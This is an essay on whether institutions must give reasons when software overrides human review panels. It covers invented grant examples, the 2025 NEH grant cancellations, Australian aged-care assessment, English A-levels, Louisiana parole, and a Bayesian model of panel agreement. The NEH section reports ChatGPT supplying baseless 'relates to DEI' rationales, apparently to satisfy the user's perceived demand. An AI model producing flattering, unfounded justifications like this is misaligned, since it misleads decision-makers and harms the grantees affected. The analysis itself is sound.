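# Reason-Giving Requirements When Automated Systems Override Human Review Panels

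## What counts as an automated override of a human review panel?

Many institutions have a group of people review a case before it is decided. Research funders convene reviewers to judge proposals, and states appoint parole boards to hear prisoners. Some institutions also run their cases through software, from fixed scoring rules to language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it). When the people and the software disagree, the software's result sometimes stands. Someone can then lose a grant or a hearing even though human assessors favoured them, or might have. Should the institution have to give reasons for that, and can anyone give them?

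### A declined grant

The following example is invented. A research funder appoints five reviewers, and all five recommend that it fund a certain project. The funder also scores every application by a formula:

score = 0.5 × track record + 0.3 × novelty + 0.2 × cost fit

The funder accepts applications that score 0.60 or above. The applicant has 0.4 for track record, 0.9 for novelty and 0.6 for cost fit. Her weighted score is 0.20 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.59, so the funder declines her application. A track record score of 0.42 would have brought her total to 0.60. The reviewers had noted that a career break explains her thin track record, but the formula has no input for career breaks.

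The five reviewers are a *human review panel*: two or more people whom an institution appoints to assess a case and recommend an outcome. Their *recommendation* is the outcome they jointly put forward, here funding. The formula is the *automated system*, meaning software whose output settles or largely settles a case. The funder is the *deploying body*, the agency, funder or company that uses the system and answers for its decisions. An *override* is an outcome that follows the system where it conflicts with the human recommendation. (Engineers often use the word the other way round, for a person who overrules a machine.)

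This definition of a panel is deliberately narrow. Software often displaces a single caseworker or teacher, but the definition excludes those cases because they lack the agreement among several reviewers that makes a panel hard to dismiss. Parole boards are a borderline case because they usually make decisions rather than just advise.

*Reasons* are the considerations that a body offers to justify a decision to the people it affects. An *explanation* is an account of how a system arrived at its output, whether or not it justifies that output. The sum above is a complete explanation with perfect *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated explanation matches what actually produced the output. Faithfulness is much harder to secure when a system is more complicated than a three-term sum. But the applicant can't learn from the sum why a career break should lose her the grant. She lacks a *contrastive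 reason*, which is a reason why the funder declined her when the panel had recommended funding. For example, the funder could tell her, "We reserve this scheme for people with an established record, whatever interrupted it," which may be a bad policy but is one she could argue with.

*Dissent* is recorded disagreement, either between one member and the rest of the panel or between the panel and the system. The five reviewers agreed with one another. If they voted before anyone ran the formula, they had not seen its result of 0.59 and could not have dissented from it. A good *override record*, the file entry containing the recommendation, the output, the reasons and any dissent, would show the order of events.

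Reviewers who vote unanimously may also have different reasons, and five of them can back a project on five different grounds. The English High Court considered this problem in *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), after a funding council refused to say why a peer-review panel had marked down a dental institute's research. Mr Justice Sedley accepted that it could be artificial to set out reasons on behalf of a group, and he did not think it inherently unfair to give none. But the court rejected the claim that nobody could explain the panel's conclusion without undermining peer review. According to the judgment, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Judgement day for dentistry experts*, that argument can only "devalue the assessment process". In the invented case, the reviewers wrote down their ground, so anyone who departs from their view has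 a specific reason to answer.

### Five ways for the system to prevail

A system can defeat a panel by several routes, and the answers to "who decided?" and "who could say why?" change with the route.

In the example as told, the result is binding because the funder adopted a threshold from which no official may depart. In law the decision belongs to the funder, which in effect made it when it wrote the rule. The officer who sends the letter can only report the score. The people who chose the weights could explain why track record counts for half, but they never considered this applicant. In England in 2020, an algorithm similarly overrode teachers' assessments of A-level students, until the government dropped it and returned to those assessments. Williams (2022), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, thinks that public authorities in England will struggle to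 justify following a system's output without further consideration unless legislation tells them to. English law forbids an authority to "fetter its discretion", which means applying a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases.

Louisiana's rule applies earlier in the process and bars cases from reaching the panel. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners whom a scoring tool, TIGER, rates as low risk may go before the parole board. ProPublica, reporting with Verite News, compared two men with the same moderate rating and similar criminal histories. Alonzo Allen had his hearing in 2021. A board member asked whether TIGER might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to parole him. Calvin Alexander, who is 70 and nearly blind, also had a hearing date, but two months beforehand prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible. Most of TIGER's inputs are fixed facts about the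 past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations, and none of them reflects what a prisoner has done in prison to change.

Alexander's case was not strictly an override, because the board never formed a view for the score to conflict with. Allen's hearing only suggests what the board might have done. Legally, the legislature made the decision when it set the condition for eligibility. Legislators can defend that condition in general terms (the bill's author said he wanted a more efficient system), and the corrections department, which runs the tool, could disclose the inputs. The board could have weighed Alexander's record in prison, but without a case before it, it has no decision to explain. ProPublica later counted 714 parole hearings in the governor's first two years in office, down from 1,785 in the previous two years. Other new laws restricted parole at the same time,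 so the score does not account for the whole drop.

A system can also re-screen cases that people have already approved. Suppose the funder had awarded the grant and, some months later, ran every live award through the formula and cancelled those scoring below 0.60. Recent terminations of approved grants in the United States resemble this. In the example, the funder makes two decisions, the second through the official with the power to revoke awards. That official could give reasons, but has more to explain than someone who declines a new application, because the funder has already accepted the panel's view. Something must have changed since then, and if the only change is the screening tool, an honest statement of reasons has to defend the tool.

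An override is easier to miss when the panel's mark goes into the formula and the system's score outweighs it, because nobody ever rejects the panel's advice. Suppose the funder gives the panel's mark a weight of 0.2 and the system's score a weight of 0.8, and keeps the funding threshold at 0.60. With full marks from the panel, the applicant at 0.59 now gets 0.2 + 0.472 = 0.672 and receives her grant. But an applicant with a system score of 0.45 gets at most 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.56. Any system score below 0.50 therefore vetoes the application whatever the panel thinks, although this is not stated in the published weights. Legally, the funder makes the decision through whoever set the weights, and only those people could explain why five reviewers together count for a fifth of the total.

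American sentencing law offers a comparison, though with a single judge instead of a panel. Williams reports that in *State v. Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges weigh a commercial risk score as one factor among many, provided they explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. A system's score is still "one factor" when it has a weight of 0.8, so the weights need to be checked before relying on that description.

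Finally, an official may sign off on the system's result without real review. Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan for unemployment-benefit appeals, in which software drafts a ruling from the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee reviews and signs it. The state hoped to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. The referee is a single assessor, not a panel, and one who forms a view only after reading the draft may never have an independent recommendation for the system to override. Disagreeing with the draft also takes more work than signing it, because the referee has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy.

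The referee is legally the one who decides, but it is harder to tell whether the referee could give reasons, because the draft already contains text that reads like reasons. Pasquale discusses *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had relied on a summary of the representations he had a duty to consider. Justice Burchett held that the minister had to "apply his own mind" to them and could not simply adopt other people's assessment of their worth. An official who signs an unread draft plainly fails that test. A challenger has fewer grounds under American law, because its courts ask for a satisfactory explanation more than for proof of consideration, and it has no rule against fettering discretion.

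### What reasons are for

The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) why public bodies give reasons, and its account fits the grant case well. Reasons show the people affected that somebody considered their arguments, and give them something to respond to. An applicant can dispute the policy if her letter explains why a career break counted against her, but if it gives only "0.59, threshold 0.60", she is left to check the arithmetic. Williams describes teachers in Houston who could not do even that. Their school district could dismiss them based on scores from a private company's algorithm, and a federal court let their claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to confirm that the scores were right.

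Reasons also let a reviewer test the decision. A Canadian court that reviews an official's decision for reasonableness starts from the reasons and asks whether they are coherent and fit the facts and the law, rather than deciding the matter afresh. Without reasons, a reviewer can do little more than ask whether somebody could have defended the outcome. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this is not enough where the law requires reasons, because the decision-maker must actually have justified the decision to the people it affects. The funder's refusal is probably justifiable, since money is short and track record is a respectable criterion, but it would fail the Canadian test if nobody at the funder had offered that justification. The test does not always apply, because Canadian law does not require reasons for every administrative decision. The law tends to require them where the person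 had a right to take part, where the effect on that person is serious, or where there is a right of appeal.

Giving reasons also makes the decision-maker think. The Canadian judges held that drafting reasons pushes officials to examine their own reasoning, and Sedley had observed in the dental case that it may concentrate the mind on the right questions. Of the purposes of giving reasons, this is the hardest to serve when decisions are automated. Sales (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, points out in the lecture *Information Law and Automated Governance* that a properly built system can leave a good audit trail, from which citizens and reviewers could learn how a body used its power in their case. That is surely right for something as simple as the grant formula, and the trail helps the applicant and the appeal committee, but it does not make anyone at the funder reconsider.

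Defenders of scoring rules can fairly reply that the thinking took place earlier, when people chose the criteria. Williams notes that people who must spell out criteria for a rules-based system may choose them more consciously and openly than an official who works from a general sense of the case. But whoever set the weight for track record was thinking about applicants in general, not the particular applicant in the panel's note. Unless someone with authority goes back to that note, only the panel the funder overrode will have considered her career break.

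### Why the deploying body owes them

The formula cannot owe the applicant anything. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) define automated decision-making as decisions that people or organisations make using automated processes, whether the process produces the decision itself or only informs a human who decides. On that definition, a person or organisation always makes the decision. They take their idea of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes an actor giving an account to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question the actor and impose consequences. A court can quash the funder's decision or order the funder to reconsider it, but it cannot impose consequences like these on a formula.

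A public authority that buys its software from a company keeps its duty to give reasons. Williams draws this from *Bridges*, a case about facial recognition at South Wales Police. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the Court of Appeal held that the force still had to satisfy itself that the software was not biased, because it could not delegate that duty. Having two people check each match before anyone acted did not satisfy the duty either. *Bridges* concerned a statutory equality duty, not a duty to give reasons, so it supports the point by analogy. Galetta (2023) argues similarly that under European Union law, which treats detailed reasoning as central, public-law standards apply to the system whether an authority's own staff or an outside firm programmed it.

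The practical objection is that a buyer may be unable to explain the system it bought. Williams concedes that suppliers may refuse to hand over their data, and suggests that a regulator inspect it in confidence and certify the system. For the grant formula, the problem would be missing records. Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", where the staff who design and run a process do not think to record the parts that matter later. A funder that never recorded who chose the weights, or why, cannot explain the choice, even if it hid nothing.

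The scope of the duty is less settled. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU law, finds the existing duty to give reasons a useful starting point for public bodies that rely on AI, but says it leaves several aspects unclear. The legal basis for applying the duty to private companies is weaker still, because all of these authorities concern public power. Cobbe and colleagues want companies to keep reviewable records of the whole process, but expressly do not argue that public-sector standards should bind them. If a firm's software rejects a candidate whom its interviewers wanted to hire, the firm is responsible for that decision, but the candidate would need a more specific source of law to obtain reasons for it.

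## Where have automated results displaced human judgement, and what reasons were given?

Only one of the four cases in this section began with a review panel. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, had put grant proposals before panels of expert reviewers. In April 2025 government staff cancelled more than 1,400 of the resulting awards after running many of the project descriptions through ChatGPT. In the other three cases, software displaces single assessors in Australia, displaced teachers in England, and stops prisoners from reaching a parole board in Louisiana. The NEH case gets the most space because a court made the government hand over its emails and spreadsheets, so outsiders can compare the reasons grantees received with how officials actually chose.

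### Grants that panels had already backed

The fullest account of the cancellations is in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the ruling by Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York. According to the ruling, a peer-review panel assesses each proposal to the NEH and staff make a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities, whose members include 26 private citizens chosen by the President, then makes its own recommendation, and the agency's chairperson decides. Except for small grants and cases of delay, the chairperson must hear from the Council before approving or rejecting a proposal, but can go against its advice. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs had followed that advice more than 90 per cent of the time, because they trusted peer review.

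This was the agency's normal route to an award, but we can't infer from that how many of the panels were unanimous. The agency rarely cancelled an award afterwards. Wolfson could remember only "a couple" of cancellations in his roughly twenty years there, and the examples he recalled involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

When President Trump took office in January 2025, he ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection with those subjects as low, medium, high or "not applicable". In March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office Trump had created, took over the process. Neither had experience of government, running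 grants or judging humanities projects. Before he first met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

The two men worked from short project descriptions in a spreadsheet. They did not open the applications or anything NEH staff had written when reviewing them. They also did not look into why a panel had backed a grant, which anyone would need to know to explain why the grant should end despite that backing.

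### The question Fox put to ChatGPT

Fox used ChatGPT to review grants that the NEH's own staff had rated "not applicable". He testified that he was looking for more grants to place "on the road to termination". The American Historical Association, one of the plaintiffs, reports in *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* that he submitted 1,162 grant descriptions. For each one, he asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no and adding a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

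Fox's question did more damage than the 120-character limit on the answer. He asked whether a project had any connection at all with an undefined topic, not why it should lose its money when reviewers had recommended it, so an answer of any length would have left that unexplained. A usable reason can fit within the limit. The invented funder's sentence from the previous section, "We reserve this scheme for people with an established record, whatever interrupted it", takes up fewer than 90 characters.

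Some of ChatGPT's answers were very odd. It answered yes for a project on the plastics industry's influence on American building codes and waste programmes between 1950 and 1980, then summarised the project and added the tag "#DEI", with no hint of what the connection might be. If Fox sent the same wording every time, that answer also broke two of the prompt's instructions, because it runs to 178 characters and contains the words "this description". ChatGPT described a plan to digitise old books with movable flaps as "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". It also answered yes for a study of American women in Paris, work on China's persecution of the Uyghurs, and a project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses.

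Other answers were arguably correct. One grant paid for digitising African-American newspapers from mid-century California, which relates to diversity in the ordinary sense. But Congress had told the NEH to support work that reflects the culture of minority communities, so under the agency's own statute an accurate "yes" described something in the project's favour. It became a ground for cancelling only because officials had already decided that a connection with DEI counted against a grant. That policy needed its own justification, which a classifier's output could not provide.

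### Who overrode the panels?

Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the ratings from NEH staff and gave the resulting lists to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had produced the rationales, and he later testified that he did not think AI was suitable for the job. In a 1 April email, he asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. So they overrode the acting chairman as well as the reviewers, although by law the chairperson, not DOGE, ran the agency.

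DOGE seems to have overruled the panels mainly through a policy of cancelling most grants, and a "no" from ChatGPT would probably have saved very few. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. If those two figures cover the whole pool, DOGE cancelled roughly 97 per cent of it. McDonald spoke of wanting "a clean slate", and Wolfson testified that Fox and Cavanaugh came to target any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it concerned DEI.

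McMahon counted the ChatGPT rationales among the ways DOGE selected grants, along with keyword searches, DEI ratings and the mere fact that an award dated from the Biden years. Still, the case is at most partly an automated override, because two officials overrode the panels. ChatGPT supplied written grounds for cancelling projects in which the agency's staff had found no relevant connection.

### What the grantees heard

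Those written grounds did not appear in the termination letter dated 1 April that McMahon reproduces. Its recipient, addressed as "NEH Grantee", was told that the grant no longer served "the agency's needs and priorities" and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms. The writers claimed "several reasonable causes" for ending it but named only one, that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. They added that exceptional circumstances ruled out the usual notice. They did not mention DEI, ChatGPT or the reviewers who had recommended the award. DOGE staff, not McDonald, had put his name at the bottom, and Fox sent the letters from an account outside the agency.

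Elizabeth Kadetsky, one of the plaintiffs, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. By her account, the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job. Her grant period was to start on 1 May 2025, but the grant was cancelled on 3 April. It is hard to see how a project that had not yet begun could have materially failed to comply with its terms, and McMahon found that DOGE had made no findings of non-compliance about particular grantees. Someone in Kadetsky's position therefore had no specific accusation to rebut, and could hardly show that her book suited priorities the letter left vague.

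Some grantees got a better explanation in informal emails. NEH's chief information officer told one that DOGE had cancelled the award and that NEH staff "didn't realize it was happening". The head of NEH's research division wrote that "this was not an agency decision". Neither email gave a justification, but both were more faithful than the official letter because they named who had acted.

The reasons given inside the government were no more dependable. On 31 March Fox told McDonald that he and Cavanaugh were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House or the federal budget office, and that the claim was a "time pressure tactic".

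### How the method came out

The plaintiffs learned through their lawsuit how DOGE had worked. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record. In December 2025 McMahon found that these contained no contemporaneous explanation of how anyone had selected the grants, and she ordered the government to produce more. It then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* dates that production to January 2026, about nine months after the letters. In February McMahon also rejected the government's claim of privilege over another 96 documents. According to the American Historical Association, the plaintiffs also asked for sanctions over deleted text and Signal messages.

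McMahon insisted on the missing papers because without them, she wrote, the court could not determine whether the agency's stated justifications reflected its actual decision-making. Her reasoning applies well beyond this case. A court can reject a bad reason on its face, but it needs the working papers to tell whether a plausible reason is untrue. These papers came out because national associations could sustain a year of litigation. A scholar who had lost a summer stipend would probably not have got that far alone.

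### What the ruling rests on

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs. She held that the government had violated the constitutional guarantee of free speech by cancelling grants because of the viewpoints it associated with them, and had denied grantees equal protection by sorting projects according to race, sex, religion and similar characteristics. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority over NEH grants. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *DOGE’s cuts to Jewish humanities grants were unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) reports that she contrasted a project DOGE cancelled, on Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust, with a grant it left alone, for studying the records of the Council of Jewish Federations.

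Government lawyers had argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that Judge McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her reply that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", which fits the view that a body that deploys software is responsible for what the software does.

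The judge also suggested why ChatGPT's answers were so poor. She wrote that it would not be surprising if ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted grounds for cancelling grants, and had supplied rationales "simply in order to satisfy the user's perceived demand". She based this inference on how little reasoning many of the rationales contained. It also assumes that earlier requests could influence later answers, as they might in one long conversation. If Fox submitted each description separately, ChatGPT had only a single question from which to infer what he wanted. Many of the examples can be explained more simply, since almost any project about people "relates at all" to diversity if nobody defines the word. But this does not explain the plastics project, for which something like the judge's suggestion seems more plausible.

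The ruling does not impose a duty to answer the panels. McMahon contrasted DOGE's methods with the agency's expert review to show that DOGE had displaced the process Congress set up. She accepted that the chairperson need not follow the Council's recommendation on an application, and that the statute does not require consulting the Council before every enforcement step after an award.

If McDonald himself had cancelled one award to save money, in a short letter that did not mention the panel, the objection to DOGE's authority would not have applied, because he was the agency's acting head. Saving money also does not single out a viewpoint or a protected group. He might still have lost, because McMahon read the statute as tying termination to a grantee's own failings, but he would not have lost for ignoring the reviewers.

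A complaint about missing reasons would normally be brought under the Administrative Procedure Act, the federal statute under which American courts require agencies to explain their decisions satisfactorily. The plaintiffs had argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary. McMahon did not decide the point because the plaintiffs could get the same remedy on their other grounds, and because the Supreme Court's interim orders in 2025 had suggested that at least some such claims about grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles demands for money from the government.

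McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations. The Authors Guild (2026), another of the plaintiffs, points out that she did not order immediate payment, and that grantees may need to sue separately for the money. The White House called the ruling "egregiously wrong". The government appealed to the federal appeals court in New York on 6 July 2026, and the Clearinghouse lists the case as ongoing. In August she ordered that 2.5 per cent of the grant money be set aside for the plaintiffs' legal fees, on a provisional basis until the government has exhausted its appeals.

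On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case, *Trump v. Thakur*, in which University of California researchers had challenged similar cancellations by the NEH and the National Science Foundation. That leaves in place a lower court's order protecting $59 million in grants, again on free-speech grounds. According to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*, the administration's lawyer argued that the government has "significant flexibility when it acts as patron", which had nothing to do with software. The justices did not rule on that argument, and another appeals court has lifted an injunction against the two presidential orders involved.

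Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that the lower court in *Thakur* sent the claims of grantees who could not claim a free-speech violation to the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon notes that this court has no general power to order an agency to undo a decision. In the western states that the lower court covers, a researcher whose only complaint is that nobody answered the panel may therefore be able to sue for money but is unlikely to get the decision reconsidered. The Legal 500 article advises grantees to keep all evidence of an agency's rationale, because the stated ground may determine which court can hear their claims.

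### Home care in Australia

An older Australian who needs help at home sees a single assessor, not a panel. The assessor records answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Since November 2025, the tool has used what the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls a "rules-based algorithm" to convert those answers into a funding level, which determines how much support the government will pay for.

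The assessor cannot change the result. Egan (2026), in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*, reports that in February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, complained to the responsible minister that "experienced clinicians are unable to override" the algorithm and asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care". As with the invented grant formula, the result is binding even though an expert may know something that the formula has no input for. The arrangement is also a strange use of money. In December 2024 the government awarded contracts worth 1.5 billion Australian dollars over five years to the organisations that carry out the assessments. It pays trained people to assess each case and uses their answers, but their opinion of the right funding level has no effect.

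The health department defends the tool on grounds of consistency, and the defence has some force. Under fixed rules, two people with the same recorded answers get the same level of funding, whichever assessor they see. If assessors could adjust the result, a persuasive family or a generous assessor might affect it. The number of people waiting also favours a uniform rule. The audit office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days. But the tool will also treat two people alike if they give the same answers and one plainly needs more help for a reason the questions don't cover.

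Critics also doubt that the answers are a sound basis to begin with. Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* notes that the tool combines eleven measures. Researchers have validated each of them, but the errors compound when the tool uses them together. To take invented figures, if each measure were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all eleven would be right for only about 57 per cent of people (0.95¹¹). The real effect on funding could be much smaller, since many errors would not move a person across the boundary between two levels, and some would cancel out. Measuring that effect would require comparing the tool's classifications with careful clinical judgements of the same people. The article adds that an expert who helped design the system is unhappy with it.

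Results should be much easier to explain here than with ChatGPT. Because the rules are fixed, the department could tell each person which answers put her at her level and what would have moved her to the next one. That explanation would be faithful and would let her correct a wrong answer, but it would not justify disregarding the assessor's view. The assessor had no say in the level and can't justify this either, so the department that made the rule must provide the justification.

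The tool attracted hundreds of complaints within months. In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, took them up, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. According to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026), the Ombudsman was examining only the complaints, not the algorithm itself, a distinction critics thought bordered on the absurd.

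The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 but didn't test the tool's clinical accuracy, so the report can't show whether the assessors or the algorithm are right more often when they disagree. A Senate committee issued an interim report in November. A new review process is planned for January 2027, and its value to an older person will depend on what the reviewer may consider. A reviewer who can only check the recorded answers against the rules will catch entry errors, but will have to confirm a result that follows correctly from answers that omit important information.

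### Exam grades in England and parole in Louisiana

After the English government dropped its A-level algorithm in 2020, it could return to teachers' assessments, which still existed, instead of defending each departure from them. A deploying body can restore a human judgement only if someone formed it and wrote it down. The NEH can restore awards because its earlier decisions are on file. This would be harder in Australia unless assessors also recorded the level of support they thought right, before or apart from the algorithm's result. Adding a box for this to the form would take little effort, and it would show how often assessors and the algorithm disagree, which both the critics and the department need to know.

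In Louisiana there is no parole board decision to restore, because the board never formed a view of the prisoners whom the risk score kept from a hearing. ProPublica reported that Calvin Alexander lost his hearing this way. Unlike the humanities scholars, he was not given an invented accusation. The letter he received accurately stated his position under the new law, but it gave him no reasoning he could contest.

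A letter explaining his score more fully would not have helped him much, because officials had no power to send him to the board. A duty on officials to explain each override would miss a case like his for two reasons. The score did not contradict any recommendation, and the officials made no choice that they could explain.

| Case | Who had judged | What the software did | What followed | What the case can show |
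|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities grants, United States, 2025 | Peer-review panels, then staff, a council and the chairperson | ChatGPT supplied short rationales that officials used in choosing grants to cancel | A court ordered the government to rescind the terminations; the government appealed | Stated reasons can differ from the real ones, and working papers can expose the gap. It cannot show that the law requires an answer to a panel |
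| Home care, Australia, since November 2025 | Single assessors | Fixed rules turn the assessor's answers into a funding level that the assessor cannot change | Complaints, an Ombudsman's report, a Senate interim report and a planned review route | A traceable result can still leave expert judgement unanswered. It cannot yet show whose judgement is more accurate |
| A-level grades, England, 2020 | Teachers | An algorithm overrode their assessments | The government dropped the algorithm and returned to the teachers' assessments | A government can reverse overrides in bulk if the human judgements are on file |
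| Parole, Louisiana, since the law of 2024 | Nobody, because the case does not reach the board | A risk score decides who may have a hearing | Hearings fell sharply, partly because of other new laws | A rule can prevent a human judgement from forming, which a duty to explain overrides would not catch |

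## How much should a unanimous panel count against the system?

We can't tell from any of these cases whose judgement was better, but an institution still has to decide which to believe when its panel and software disagree. It can treat the panel's vote and the system's output as evidence about the same fact and work out which is stronger. The answer depends heavily on whether the reviewers could all be wrong for the same reason.

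### Five independent reviewers

For the invented funder, we can suppose that each project is either sound or unsound, with even odds before review. Each of the five reviewers is right 70 per cent of the time, and the system is right 90 per cent of the time. All their mistakes are independent, so one mistake doesn't make another more likely. These round figures are illustrative, not estimates.

A reviewer recommends 70 per cent of sound projects and 30 per cent of unsound ones. By Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, one recommendation multiplies the odds that a project is sound by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Five independent recommendations multiply them by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69. The system rejects 90 per cent of unsound projects and 10 per cent of sound ones, so its rejection divides the odds by 9. If the odds were even at the start, they are now 69/9, or about 7.7 to 1,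 that the panel is right.

Out of 10,000 projects, the five reviewers are unanimous on about 1,705, and they are right on 1,681 of those and wrong on 24. The system contradicts about 168 of the correct unanimous panels and 22 of the mistaken ones. A funder that always followed the system would correct 22 mistakes but make 168 new ones.

The same funder could still say truthfully that the system is more accurate than the panel. The system is right 90 per cent of the time, while a majority of five such reviewers is right 84 per cent of the time. But the reviewers are most reliable when they are unanimous, and in those cases they are right 98.6 per cent of the time.

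The panel's advantage shrinks quickly if the reviewers are less accurate. If each is right less than about 61 per cent of the time, the system is more likely to be right even when five independent reviewers all disagree with it. The advantage also depends on how many projects are sound. If only one in five is, the odds in favour of a panel that recommends funding fall from 7.7:1 to 1.9:1.

The idea that agreement among fallible people strengthens the case for their conclusion goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. His jury theorem of 1785 concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members' judgments are independent, then a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches certainty. *Jury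 Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls that last conclusion untenable because the conditions behind it rarely all hold at once.

Independence is the harder condition to meet, and a secret ballot does not ensure it. Reviewers who never speak to one another still read the same application and often share the methods and assumptions of their field. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that on many expert panels, every vote rests on one body of evidence. If an application conceals a fatal weakness, five careful reviewers may miss it just as one would.

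### Reviewers who share a mistake

Suppose that in some fraction of cases, *c*, all five reviewers merely repeat one shared signal, such as a confident colleague's opinion or a misleading pilot result. The signal is right 70 per cent of the time, like a single reviewer. In the remaining cases they judge independently, as before. The weight of a unanimous vote is then:

weight = [0.7c + 0.168(1 − c)] / [0.3c + 0.0024(1 − c)]

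The numerator is the chance that all five reviewers are right, either because their shared signal is right or because each is right independently (0.7⁵ = 0.168). The denominator is the chance that all five are wrong. The system's output still counts 9 to 1 against the panel, so the funder should believe the panel only if the panel's weight is above 9.

| Share of cases with one shared signal (*c*) | Weight of a unanimous vote | Correct panels overridden, per 10,000 cases | Mistaken panels overridden, per 10,000 cases |
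|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 to 1 | 168 | 22 |
| 5% | 11 to 1 | 195 | 156 |
| 7% | 8.8 to 1 | 205 | 209 |
| 20% | 4.4 to 1 | 274 | 557 |
| 50% | 2.9 to 1 | 434 | 1,361 |

The system and the unanimous panel are equally likely to be right when *c* is just under 7 per cent. At 20 per cent, the system is about twice as likely to be right as the panel, even though each reviewer is as accurate as before and the reviewers judge independently in four cases out of five.

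A small amount of copying does so much damage because five independent reviewers are hardly ever all wrong, while five who repeat one signal are all wrong 30 per cent of the time. At *c* = 20 per cent, about 97 per cent of mistaken unanimous votes come from a shared signal. Copying is also more common when the panel is unanimous, occurring in nearly three-fifths of those cases compared with a fifth of all cases.

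Unanimous agreement can become weaker evidence as reviewers are added. With *c* at 20 per cent, three reviewers who agree count about 5.1 to 1, five count 4.4 to 1, and ten count 2.7 to 1. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in a similar model. It uses the example of a laboratory test for the origin of a Roman pot, with a 30 per cent error rate and a 1 per cent chance that contamination has made the test useless. Confidence peaks after five matching results and then falls towards 50 per cent, because a longer run of perfect agreement is more likely to be the result of contamination. The weight of a unanimous panel falls less far, because even a shared signal is worth one reviewer's opinion.

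A lone dissenter can therefore strengthen the majority's case. In this model, a 4–1 vote proves that the reviewers were not all repeating one signal, so it favours the majority's view by (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, whatever the value of *c*. If *c* is 20 per cent, the funder should follow the system over a unanimous panel, but should follow the panel if one member dissents. Gunn and colleagues connect their result with a rule in ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously condemned.

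It would be rash to base a funding policy on that result, because it depends on copying being all or nothing. Influence in a real panel is more uneven. One forceful member might sway three others but not the fifth, and the resulting 4–1 vote would also rest mostly on one opinion. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a single very influential source can limit a group's accuracy no matter how large the group gets.

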